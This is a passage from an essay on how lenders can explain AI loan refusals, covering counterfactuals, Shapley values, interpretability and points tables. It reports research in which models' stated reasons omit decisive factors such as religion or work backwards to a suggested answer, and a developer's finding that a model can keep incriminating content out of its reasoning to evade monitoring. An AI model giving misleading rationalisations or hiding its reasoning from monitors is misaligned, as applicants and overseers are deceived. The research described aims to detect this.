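This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from the hint test that traces are worthless, but it helps Anna's lender much less. Suppose the trace accurately describes her rent and missed payments but omits the remark about her religion that turned an approval into a refusal. The omission hides the ground on which she could contest the decision. The Court allows a lender to simplify, but an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor does not describe the procedure applied to her. The criticism does give the lender a reason to generate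 several traces of a file instead of one, and to read them all.

### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Exam questions with planted hints are very different from lending decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Its software had no preset list of biases to look for. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. The software then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and compared the decisions. It reported a factor if the effect was statistically significant and the model cited the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

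Religion was one of the reported factors. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the result. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look sensible to a clerk who saw only that one.

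Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often without citing gender. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. The tone of Anna's letter might therefore affect her score, and neither she nor the lender would learn of it from the model's reasons.

These effects are small, and all seven models are now old. Newer models showed no significant gap between names in Vohra and Ravikiran's tests. But the seven-model study is good evidence that a model's reasons can be relevant, plausible and drawn from the file and still leave out what changed the decision. Training a model to reason did not obviously help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned biases on the loan task as a comparable model without that training.

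xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception, since its traces often discussed applicants' demographics openly. In the loan task they tended to call these details irrelevant. That doesn't prove that the details had no effect, so a lender would still have to test whether the decision changes without them.

### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

The Court was open to counterfactual explanations, and a lender could ask the model to write one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on simple tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Because there were only 1,920 combinations of age and education, the researchers could run the model on every one and find the smallest change that actually flipped its prediction.

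When researchers asked seven models for a change that would flip the prediction, the suggested change worked 97% of the time on the income task but was usually far larger than necessary. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change that would work, the suggested changes were often too small, and only 36% flipped the income prediction. Across all three tasks, the models found the true minimum about 15% of the time.

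In Anna's case, the first kind of answer might be that she would have got the loan with an income of €10,000, no missed payments and ten years in her job, which is true but useless to her. The second might be that €2,450 a month would have been enough. She could act on that, but it is probably false, so the lender may refuse her again if she reapplies with the higher income.

The models often approached the task in the wrong way. Mayne and colleagues read 30 traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found none in which the model tried to predict its own decision. It discussed the prediction as if another system had made it. Explicitly telling a model to predict its own behaviour barely improved the results.

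### Evidence that self-written reasons help

Some of the same researchers later reached a more favourable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed other language models a decision and asked them to predict the decision in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. They calculated

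gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of observers' mistakes that the explanation corrects. If they are right 70% of the time without it and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information that an outsider lacks.

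Self-written reasons are therefore much better than none, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. If 6% of a lender's 10,000 refusal letters were this misleading, 600 people would receive one. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving, which would kill four women. The model chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

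When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations misled observers most often about education and occupation, while the protected traits of sex and race made no difference. A letter to Anna might therefore be wrong about how much her job counted.

Developers can also train a model to explain itself better. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of experiments in which they edited a prompt and recorded whether the model's behaviour changed. They then trained two models to predict whether such edits would change their own answers. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training, and ended up predicting about as well as a stronger model that read the same conversation.

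Training models to write explanations in free text worked less well. The trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on examples could correctly identify which factors had influenced them, but struggled to name those factors when asked to explain a decision.

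It is unclear whether a model has any special access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of it, since a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. But they ran that comparison on only two small models, and the more favourable evidence from Mayne and colleagues includes much larger ones.

### The models of late 2026

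It is unclear whether the newest models have more faithful traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what its trace contains, and less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which a lender would not do. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less of it in more powerful models. They also found that none of the three leading developers publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness. A lender would have to run its own tests to learn how often Astra's traces omit a decisive fact in a loan file.

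Traces are more informative when a task is so hard that the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve it. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. This helps people who monitor AI agents on long projects more than it helps Anna. A model can rate a short loan file without writing a trace, so any trace it does write may not contain whatever determined the score. The range of tasks Astra can complete without a trace has also grown considerably, according to Davies and Bearman.

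### Officials rationalise too

A lender might object that nobody holds its clerks to this standard. A recruiter swayed by biased recommendations, like the participants in the University of Washington experiment, is unlikely to give the software's bias as a reason for rejecting someone. A judge reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the stated reasons are lawful and supported by the file, not what the official was thinking. If Anna cannot afford the loan because of her rent, her rent justifies the refusal, whatever caused it.

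This is the best argument for accepting a model's reasons, and it is partly right, because a justification is useful even when it does not describe the real cause of a decision. But an official can be questioned. Anna's lawyer can ask a clerk why another applicant with the same rent and two missed payments got a loan. The clerk has to explain the difference or concede the point, and may face consequences for lying. A clerk who has given a written reason is also under some pressure to apply it to the next applicant. A model will also answer the lawyer, but its answer is more generated text with the same weaknesses. The reason it gave Anna does not affect the next file, which starts from a fresh prompt.

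The law also treats human and automated decisions differently. The duty to explain the procedure actually applied concerns automated decisions, and a good justification invented afterwards does not fulfil it. There is a sensible reason for this difference, which could be called a double standard. A model's bias can affect everyone who applies, while one clerk's prejudice affects only the files that clerk handles.

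In one respect, a model's reasons are easier to check than a person's. The lender can run Anna's file again without her letter and see whether the result changes, but it cannot make a clerk forget the letter. The lender therefore has little excuse for sending her the model's reasons unchecked.

### A draft to be tested

A lender should therefore not rely on the model's own reasons alone to explain an automated refusal. The 2025 ruling first requires that the explanation be true of the decision, and nobody would know whether those reasons were. The lender can defend using them as a draft if it turns each reason into a prediction and tests it.

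Suppose the model writes that Anna's two missed payments weighed heavily against her and that it took her hospital stay into account. Her score rises when the lender removes both payments, so the lender can keep the first statement. Removing her letter, the only place that mentions the hospital, does not change the score, so the lender has to delete the second statement.

These tests check only the reasons the model gave. To find factors it left out, the lender also has to take many files and vary details that no explanation mentions, such as religion or the tone of a letter. Software can do much of this work. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 in computing fees on the 5 to 15 experiments they used to investigate one unexpected behaviour. That is a small expense for a loan decision, but it may seem large to a company deciding on a €10 phone contract.

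The lender can also use the trace to spot possible problems. If Anna's religion appears in it, someone should stop the decision and investigate, even if the detail is described there as irrelevant. But a trace that leaves out her religion is very weak evidence that it played no part in the decision.

Counterfactuals that a model writes about its own decisions are the easiest draft explanations to check, because each one includes a change to test and a predicted result. The lender can ask the model for 20 of them, test all 20, and send Anna the smallest realistic change that gets her the loan.

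## Explanations from testing a model and from inspecting its internals

A lender can explain Anna's refusal by changing her file and seeing how the score changes, which requires only the model's outputs. Someone who has the weights can also inspect the calculation that produced the score. Neither method relies on anything the model wrote about itself.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

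Six months before the GDPR applied, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted companies to give these explanations for approvals as well as refusals, even though they did not think the GDPR contained a binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice later found that it did.

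In their definition, a counterfactual explanation gives new values for some of the facts in a file and the score that would have resulted if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally it changes as little as possible. To find it, a program looks for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Anna's real file, f(x′) is the score of the altered file, and y′ is the score she needs. The function d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to reaching y′, and the program raises it until the altered file's score is close enough to y′.

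The distance d has to compare euros with missed payments. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between people, then add up the results. Suppose incomes typically differ from the median by €500 and missed payments by one. Removing one of Anna's missed payments is then a change of 1, and raising her income by €600 is a change of 1.2. If either would get her the loan, the program chooses removing the missed payment. If most applicants have no missed payments, the typical difference is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the lender has to choose a weight itself.

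A poor choice of distance measure can produce impossible suggestions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. When they measured distance without adjusting for how much each input typically varies, the suggestions included grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student can have. The adjustment brought the suggestions back into the normal range.

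Their network had 941 weights, and they could calculate from the weights in which direction to change each input. A lender that rents a language model cannot do this. It has to list realistic changes and try them one by one, so it may miss a smaller change that would alter the decision.

### What each result obliges the lender to do

Suppose the lender's model draws its scores at random, so the lender runs each version of Anna's file 25 times and takes the average.

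| Version of the file | Average score |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 55 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 61 |
| A different surname | 52 |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 3.7, as in the earlier example, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.0. A 3-point difference between surnames is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. With only five runs of each version, the standard error would be 2.3, and the lender could not tell whether the difference was due to chance.

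The lender should tell Anna about the missed payment. If she disputes the entry, the lender should check it with the credit bureau and score her again if it is wrong. But the lender can't say that she would have received the loan unless it decides on the average score from several runs. If it uses a single run, a file that averages 61 will still fall below 60 almost four times in ten, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

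The surname does not explain the refusal, since Anna fails under either name and her own name helps her. The effect matters more to other applicants, because someone with the other surname who scored 58 might have passed with Anna's. The lender has to repeat the test on many files with many names. If the effect persists and the names suggest ethnic origin, the lender should stop using the model for these decisions until it has fixed the problem. Under Recital 71, controllers should prevent discriminatory effects, and the stricter rule on sensitive data may also apply. Anna arguably has a right to know about the effect too, because it is part of how the model arrived at her score.

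In the law school example, the program produced counterfactuals that changed Black students' race to White. Wachter and colleagues treat this as evidence that the prediction depends on race, although it does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a lender that stops testing once it finds that the missed payment affected the decision will not learn that the surname did too.

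### Changing one thing in a letter

Changing two missed payments to one on a form clearly alters a single thing, but it is harder to alter a single thing in Anna's letter. Deleting her sentence about the hospital removes a fact, but it also shortens the letter and perhaps makes it sound colder. If the score then moves by four points, the lender doesn't know which of these mattered. Counting the changed words doesn't help, because adding "not" can reverse the letter's meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it intact.

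The program may also find a change that nobody would accept as a reason. Computer scientists can alter a photograph so slightly that people hardly notice, yet an image classifier puts it in a different category. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for such a photograph is essentially the same as searching for a counterfactual, and they wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for data as complex as natural images. In Anna's case, the program might find that she would have got the loan if she had ended her letter with "Best wishes" instead of "Yours sincerely". That could be true, and it would give her an excellent reason to contest the decision, but it would not tell her what to do about her finances.

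The lender can make the problem manageable by changing the letter's facts instead of its words. It first lists those facts, for example that Anna was in hospital and that she has since set up a direct debit. It then writes several versions that mention the hospital stay and several that leave it out, all worded differently, and compares the average scores of the two groups. If the wording changes the score as much as the facts do, the lender cannot honestly offer a counterfactual about the letter, and it should reconsider whether the model ought to score letters.

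### Dividing the score among the facts

A counterfactual tells Anna what would have changed the result, but not how much her income counted for her or her missed payments against her. Feature attribution divides the score among the facts in the file. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply it to language models that support decisions. The contribution of fact i is

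φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the total number of facts, the sum runs over every set S of facts that excludes i, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the score when the model sees only those facts. In other words, the method adds the facts to an empty file one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score from adding fact i.

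With two facts there are only two orders. Suppose the model gives these scores:

| What the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 50 |
| Income only | 65 |
| Missed payments only | 38 |
| Both | 55 |

If income comes first, it raises the score by 15 points, from 50 to 65. If it comes second, it raises the score by 17, from 38 to 55. Its contribution is the average, +16. The missed payments lower the score by 12 points when they come first and by 10 when they come second, so their contribution is −11. The two contributions add up to 5, the difference between Anna's 55 and the 50 that the model gives an empty file.

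Removing one fact at a time would give +17 and −10, which add up to 7 instead of 5. The gap can be much larger. In the example based on the Bayreuth judgment, Anna's two missed payments together lowered her score by 13 points, but each seemed harmless when removed alone. The Shapley method assigns −6.5 points to each missed payment.

But Anna could easily misread that figure. If she proved that she had paid in April, she might expect to gain 6.5 points, but she would gain nothing, because the March payment alone would still lower her score by all 13. A Shapley value divides responsibility for a score fairly among the facts behind it, but does not predict what happens when one fact changes. A letter that contained only Shapley values could therefore encourage people to dispute entries when correcting them would not change their scores.

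### How stable the contributions are

Random scores cause a further problem because the calculation uses most combinations of facts more than once. Naudot and colleagues show that if the model draws a new score each time, the contributions may no longer add up. They fix this by storing the first score for each combination and reusing it. But if that first score happens to be unusually high or low, the error stays in the calculation, so the lender would have to store an average of several runs instead.

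The number of runs grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, so at 25 runs per combination the lender would run the model 25,600 times to explain one refusal. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations. Naudot and colleagues also tried a shortcut that combines only facts that are close together in the prompt. In one of their four-fact examples, it distributed only 1.25 of the 2 points available and gave two interchangeable facts different contributions. A lender that used it might tell Anna that one debt counted twice as much as an identical one only because of where they appeared in her file.

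The usual solution is to try a random sample of combinations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the estimated contribution of each token varies significantly with the random seed, the number that determines which combinations the program tries. If Anna asked twice, she could get different explanations of the same decision. The paper proposes training a second model to predict the contributions directly, which is faster and more stable. But stable predictions can still be wrong, so the lender would have to check some of them against the full calculation.

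Grouping features works better for a loan file. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies a version of the method to financial texts, also lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation and suggests combining features into structured groups. Anna's lender could use four groups, such as income, housing costs, payment history and the letter. Four groups have only 16 combinations, which would take 400 runs at 25 runs per combination. Anna would also probably find four numbers easier to read than forty.

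Shapley values can also help check the reasons a language model gives for its decisions. AlMarri and colleagues asked their models which facts had counted for or against a borrower, treated the answers as unverified claims, and compared them with estimated Shapley values. They took a mismatch as a warning against using the model. If the lender's model writes that Anna's income hardly mattered, but the estimated Shapley value for her income is +16, the lender should not send her that explanation.

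### Following a fact through the model

Neither method can show why a missed payment worsens Anna's score. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer such questions by studying the model's internal computations. The model computes the score from the prompt through many layers, each of which produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers search these activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme.

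Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internals of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and how strongly each affected the others. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

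In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it with interventions, changing activations in the original model while it ran. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

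An attribution graph can also reveal that a model's explanation is false. The researchers gave Claude a calculation involving a cosine it could not work out, and told it that a person had got the answer 4. Claude's written reasoning looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that Claude had started from the 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate result that would fit. The same technique might show that a remark about religion had influenced Anna's score even though the trace discussed only her rent.

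The main problem for a lender is the success rate. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If the rate were the same for loan files, about three in four rejected applicants would get no explanation, and the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse. The graphs also do not explain attention, the part of the model that selects which earlier words to use. In the cosine example, they did not show why Claude had used the person's answer at all. They also would not show Anna why the model used her missed payments and ignored her hospital stay.

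### A bias that the reasoning did not mention

Researchers can make use of a model's internals without tracing a whole decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that differed only in details suggesting race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in a simple test. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

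The models' reasoning gave no sign of this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Because realistic details brought the bias out, a lender should test with its real prompt rather than a simplified one.

Karvonen and Marks then removed most of the bias from four open-weight models. They fed each model made-up texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction in the activations that corresponds to race or gender. While the model runs, the edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

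v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If texts about men average 4 along the gender direction and texts about women average −2, the edit sets that value to 1 for every file, whatever name is on it.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also worked when the résumé left out the name and mentioned only membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, where deleting names would not have fixed the gap. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

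The directions came from made-up texts, so a European lender could use this method without recording its real applicants' ethnic origin. But the study covered only Black and White candidates and two genders, so the lender would have to test whether the same edit works for a Turkish surname in Germany, for example.

If neutralising the gender direction removes a gap between groups, the model was probably using gender, or something closely tied to it. But this edit is a repair, so it does not explain why the model refused Anna.

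### Are single neurons readable?

Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement model because most researchers believed that the original model's neurons were unreadable. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer, and each neuron produces one number. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers trained new features to separate those things. Every explanation therefore depended on an imperfect copy of the model.

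Recent work challenges that belief. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from trained features. They also traced computations directly through the neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the open model Qwen3-32B. About 90% had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

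Anthropic published similar evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which explains the seemingly strange mixture. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

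*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested how well short descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons respond. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the studied model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

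This is real progress, but readable neurons do not make a decision readable, because someone still has to work out which of them moved Anna's score. The remaining 7.8% came to 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, so if Anna's file has 500 tokens, there are 160,000 activations to examine in a single layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post that tested 23 open models, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

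Neurons may be more helpful for a narrower question, such as whether the model used her illness. An expert could find the neurons that respond to illness, switch them off and see whether the score changes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that adjusting neurons can steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The paper did not test loan decisions.

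### Internal states in words

Even a well-labelled neuron would mean little to Anna. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, since a description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain information about the activation.

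Anthropic tested the method on a model it had deliberately given a hidden motivation. An auditing system that used the descriptions found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without the descriptions, the success rate was less than 3%. This is a large improvement on a hard task, but the system still failed at least 85% of the time.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that the model represents at an intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

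Suppose such a tool described an activation from Anna's file as "applicant has been seriously ill and may lose income". That description could be wrong, even though it would look like the explanation a court wants. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes invent details that are not in the text, and its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The training also rewards a description for matching the activation, not for identifying what determined the score. The model may well represent Anna's illness without using it to score her. To find out whether the illness affected her score, the lender would have to remove the hospital stay from her letter or suppress the activation, and score her again.

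### Who can give Anna the explanation

The table applies three parts of the four-part test derived from *Dun & Bradstreet*. It omits the part requiring an explanation to be specific to Anna, because every method can meet it by starting from her own file.

| Method | True of this decision? | Intelligible? | Usable for a challenge? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual tests | Yes, for the changes tested | Yes | Yes | Outputs |
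| Shapley values | Partly, as an average over files nobody submitted | Yes, if grouped | Partly; they do not predict the effect of a correction | Outputs |
| Attribution graphs and neurons | Only where interventions confirm them | Only after an expert translates them | Yes, if they reveal an unlawful factor | Weights |
| Descriptions of internal states | Uncertain without another test | Yes | As a lead to investigate | Weights |

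Counterfactual tests do best, and the Court's remark about how different data would have changed the result supports using them. They are also the cheapest, and a lender can run them on a rented model as long as the supplier keeps the version available. A lender that can afford only one method should choose counterfactual tests and add grouped Shapley values where several facts overlap.

They leave out the principle behind the result, as the second letter to Anna does. Methods that inspect a model's internals might one day supply that principle, for example by showing that the model treats any gap in payments as a sign of unemployment. None of the studies described here did this for a real loan decision.

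A lender that rents a closed model cannot inspect its internals. It can ask the developer to run the inspection on Anna's file, but it would have to trust the answer unless the contract allows an independent expert to check. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can hire that expert itself. Much of the recent research also suits open models better. Anthropic released its description tool for several of them, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026, forum post) points out that outsiders do not know whether the neuron findings apply to the laboratories' closed models.

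The developers have the necessary access, but their researchers are working on other problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. It now concentrates on catching and explaining dangerous behaviour, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Techniques for investigating an AI agent that hacked a computer may later help explain credit decisions. For now, a lender that needs to answer Anna within a month should plan on rerunning her file.

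## Letting the language model read the documents while fixed rules decide

The lender has to rerun Anna's file because nobody can read the calculation that produced her score of 55. It could avoid this by using the language model only to read her documents and fill in a form, then scoring the form with a short public table of points.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that organisations should use interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A person can follow how an interpretable model reaches each prediction. Rudin thought that explaining opaque models would probably perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm.

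*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. SyRI's secrecy made it a black box by that definition, even if its indicators were few enough to fit on a page. The paper expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an equally accurate interpretable model.

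The usual reply is that an equally accurate simple model may not exist. A short points table cannot reflect that a high rent matters less for an applicant with large savings, unless its designer thought of that combination. A random forest can find many such combinations by itself. If the lender's predictions get worse, it will refuse more people who would have repaid.

The objection is sound in principle, but it is a weak argument for letting a language model decide. In Datta and Prahallad's test on credit card clients, the random forest had an AUC of 0.79 and Claude 0.72. Suppose, as an invented example, that a points table reached 0.77 on the same data. Out of 100 pairs, each made up of one defaulter and one reliable client, it would rank about two more wrongly than the forest and five fewer than Claude. A lender would have to measure its own table on old loans. But there may be little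 accuracy to lose, since in *CredWise* even a recalibrated XGBoost model predicted barely better than assigning everyone the average default rate.

### Anna's score from a points table

The system would work in five steps:

1. The lender decides which facts count and defines each one exactly, for example "payments more than 30 days late in the past 24 months".
2. The language model reads Anna's payslips, lease, employment contract and credit report. It enters each fact in the form, together with the passage it comes from.
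3. Ordinary software checks that the quoted passages really appear in the documents.
4. Anna sees the form and can correct it before the lender decides.
5. The software looks up the points for each fact, adds them and compares the total with the threshold.

| Fact | Source | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | None | Everyone starts with 40 | 40 |
| €1,500 a month left after rent | Payslip (€2,400) and lease (€900) | 1 for each €100 | 15 |
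| Two years in her job | Start date in her contract | 10 for two years or more | 10 |
| Two missed payments | Credit report, March and April | Minus 5 for each | −10 |
| **Total** | | | **55** |

The threshold is 60, so the lender refuses the loan. Anna can see from the table that she would have reached 60 with one missed payment instead of two, but only 57 with a rent of €700. She can work this out on paper, without the lender running any experiments. The same form gives her both this explanation and a way to correct the decision. If she did pay in April, she marks that line as wrong, and her score rises to 60 once the lender confirms the correction.

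The fixed points also avoid the problem with Shapley values, which could attribute 6.5 points to a correction that would gain Anna nothing. In this table a missed payment subtracts 5 points whatever else is in the file, so correcting one always gains her 5.

The table has no line for Anna's stay in hospital, and the lender has to decide whether to add one. If it adds a rule that payments missed during a hospital stay do not count, Anna scores 65. If it doesn't, she can still argue her case to a loan officer using a table they can both read. The lender has also fixed its criteria in advance, as the Court of Justice requires for passenger screening.

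### Where the points come from

The lender shouldn't make up the points. It can take old loans whose outcome it knows and use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much each fact multiplies the odds of repayment. If it wants 10 points to stand for a doubling of the odds, the formula is

points = 10 × log₂(odds multiplier)

Suppose each missed payment multiplies the odds by 0.7. The formula gives −5.1 points, which the lender rounds to −5. Two years in a job earn 10 points if they double the odds, and every extra €100 after rent earns 1 point if it multiplies the odds by 1.07. These multipliers are invented, but real ones would help a German lender show that the facts it uses predict default, as Section 31 requires.

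### Studies that separate reading from deciding

The closest test of this design is in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026). A language model writes ten yes-or-no features in plain language and determines which apply to each case. Logistic regression then weights the features and makes the prediction. The method improves the features over several rounds of training.

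One test used HELOC, a dataset about American homeowners who applied for a line of credit. When the language model decided alone, it did no better than chance. Half the applicants were actually at risk, but the model labeled 81% as at risk, which at chance level means it wrongly flagged about four in five of the good borrowers. With the ten features and fixed weights, the predictions stayed balanced. A refusal might then refer to revolving debt above 40% of the credit limit, which a loan officer can check against a credit report.

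This is good evidence for not letting the model make the decision, but much weaker evidence that the model can read documents accurately, because the HELOC data already consists of columns of figures. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* also leaves open whether its explanations would satisfy American credit law, which would require audits for fairness and for features that stand in for protected traits.

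*Rule Forest* (2025) applies a similar idea to unstructured text in venture capital, where successful companies are rare. A language model generates many simple yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" adds the same amount to a company's score. An expert can add questions, which in the experiment increased the share of selected companies that succeeded. A lender could let its loan officers add questions too, although choosing start-ups is very different from judging borrowers.

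The lender might also want a language model to write the refusal letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tested whether a model could accurately reproduce a ranking it was given of the factors behind a credit prediction, and whether it could work out the ranking on its own. The paper concludes that language models are best used to put auditable rankings into words and should not replace the methods that produce them. Anna's lender could therefore let a model write the sentences around her points, as long as ordinary software inserts the numbers.

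### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, now uses a public points table, although it gets its data from companies and public registers rather than from a language model. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that on 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced a score based on about 250 data points with one based on twelve criteria. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* lists the criteria, which include payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest credit card and the instalment loans they took out in the past year. Scores range from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA shows people the same score that companies see.

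SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with no payment defaults. Someone who has settled a default gets 100 points at first, 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is open. People also get points for staying at one address, from none for up to seven months to 94 for 20 years or more, because SCHUFA's statistics link recent moves to a higher risk of payment problems.

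Anyone can now see that a person who moves house after 20 years loses 94 points, while a person with a default settled two years ago loses 112. That may be statistically justified, but many people would find it hard to accept, and under the old score they could not have known about it.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints from March to May 2026. One customer asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Another had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695. People also complained of getting general answers to specific questions. One person could correct the age of an address only by paying for an official certificate of registration. The federation picked out striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are, but they do show that publishing the criteria is not enough if people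 cannot easily correct the facts.

It is unclear how much accuracy SCHUFA gave up. SCHUFA says its customers' tests confirmed that the score still predicts well, but Huertas cites no figure and warns that using fewer criteria may reduce the score's predictive power. By SCHUFA's count, 83% of people stayed in the same risk class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. These figures show how similar the old and new scores are, but not which predicts defaults better.

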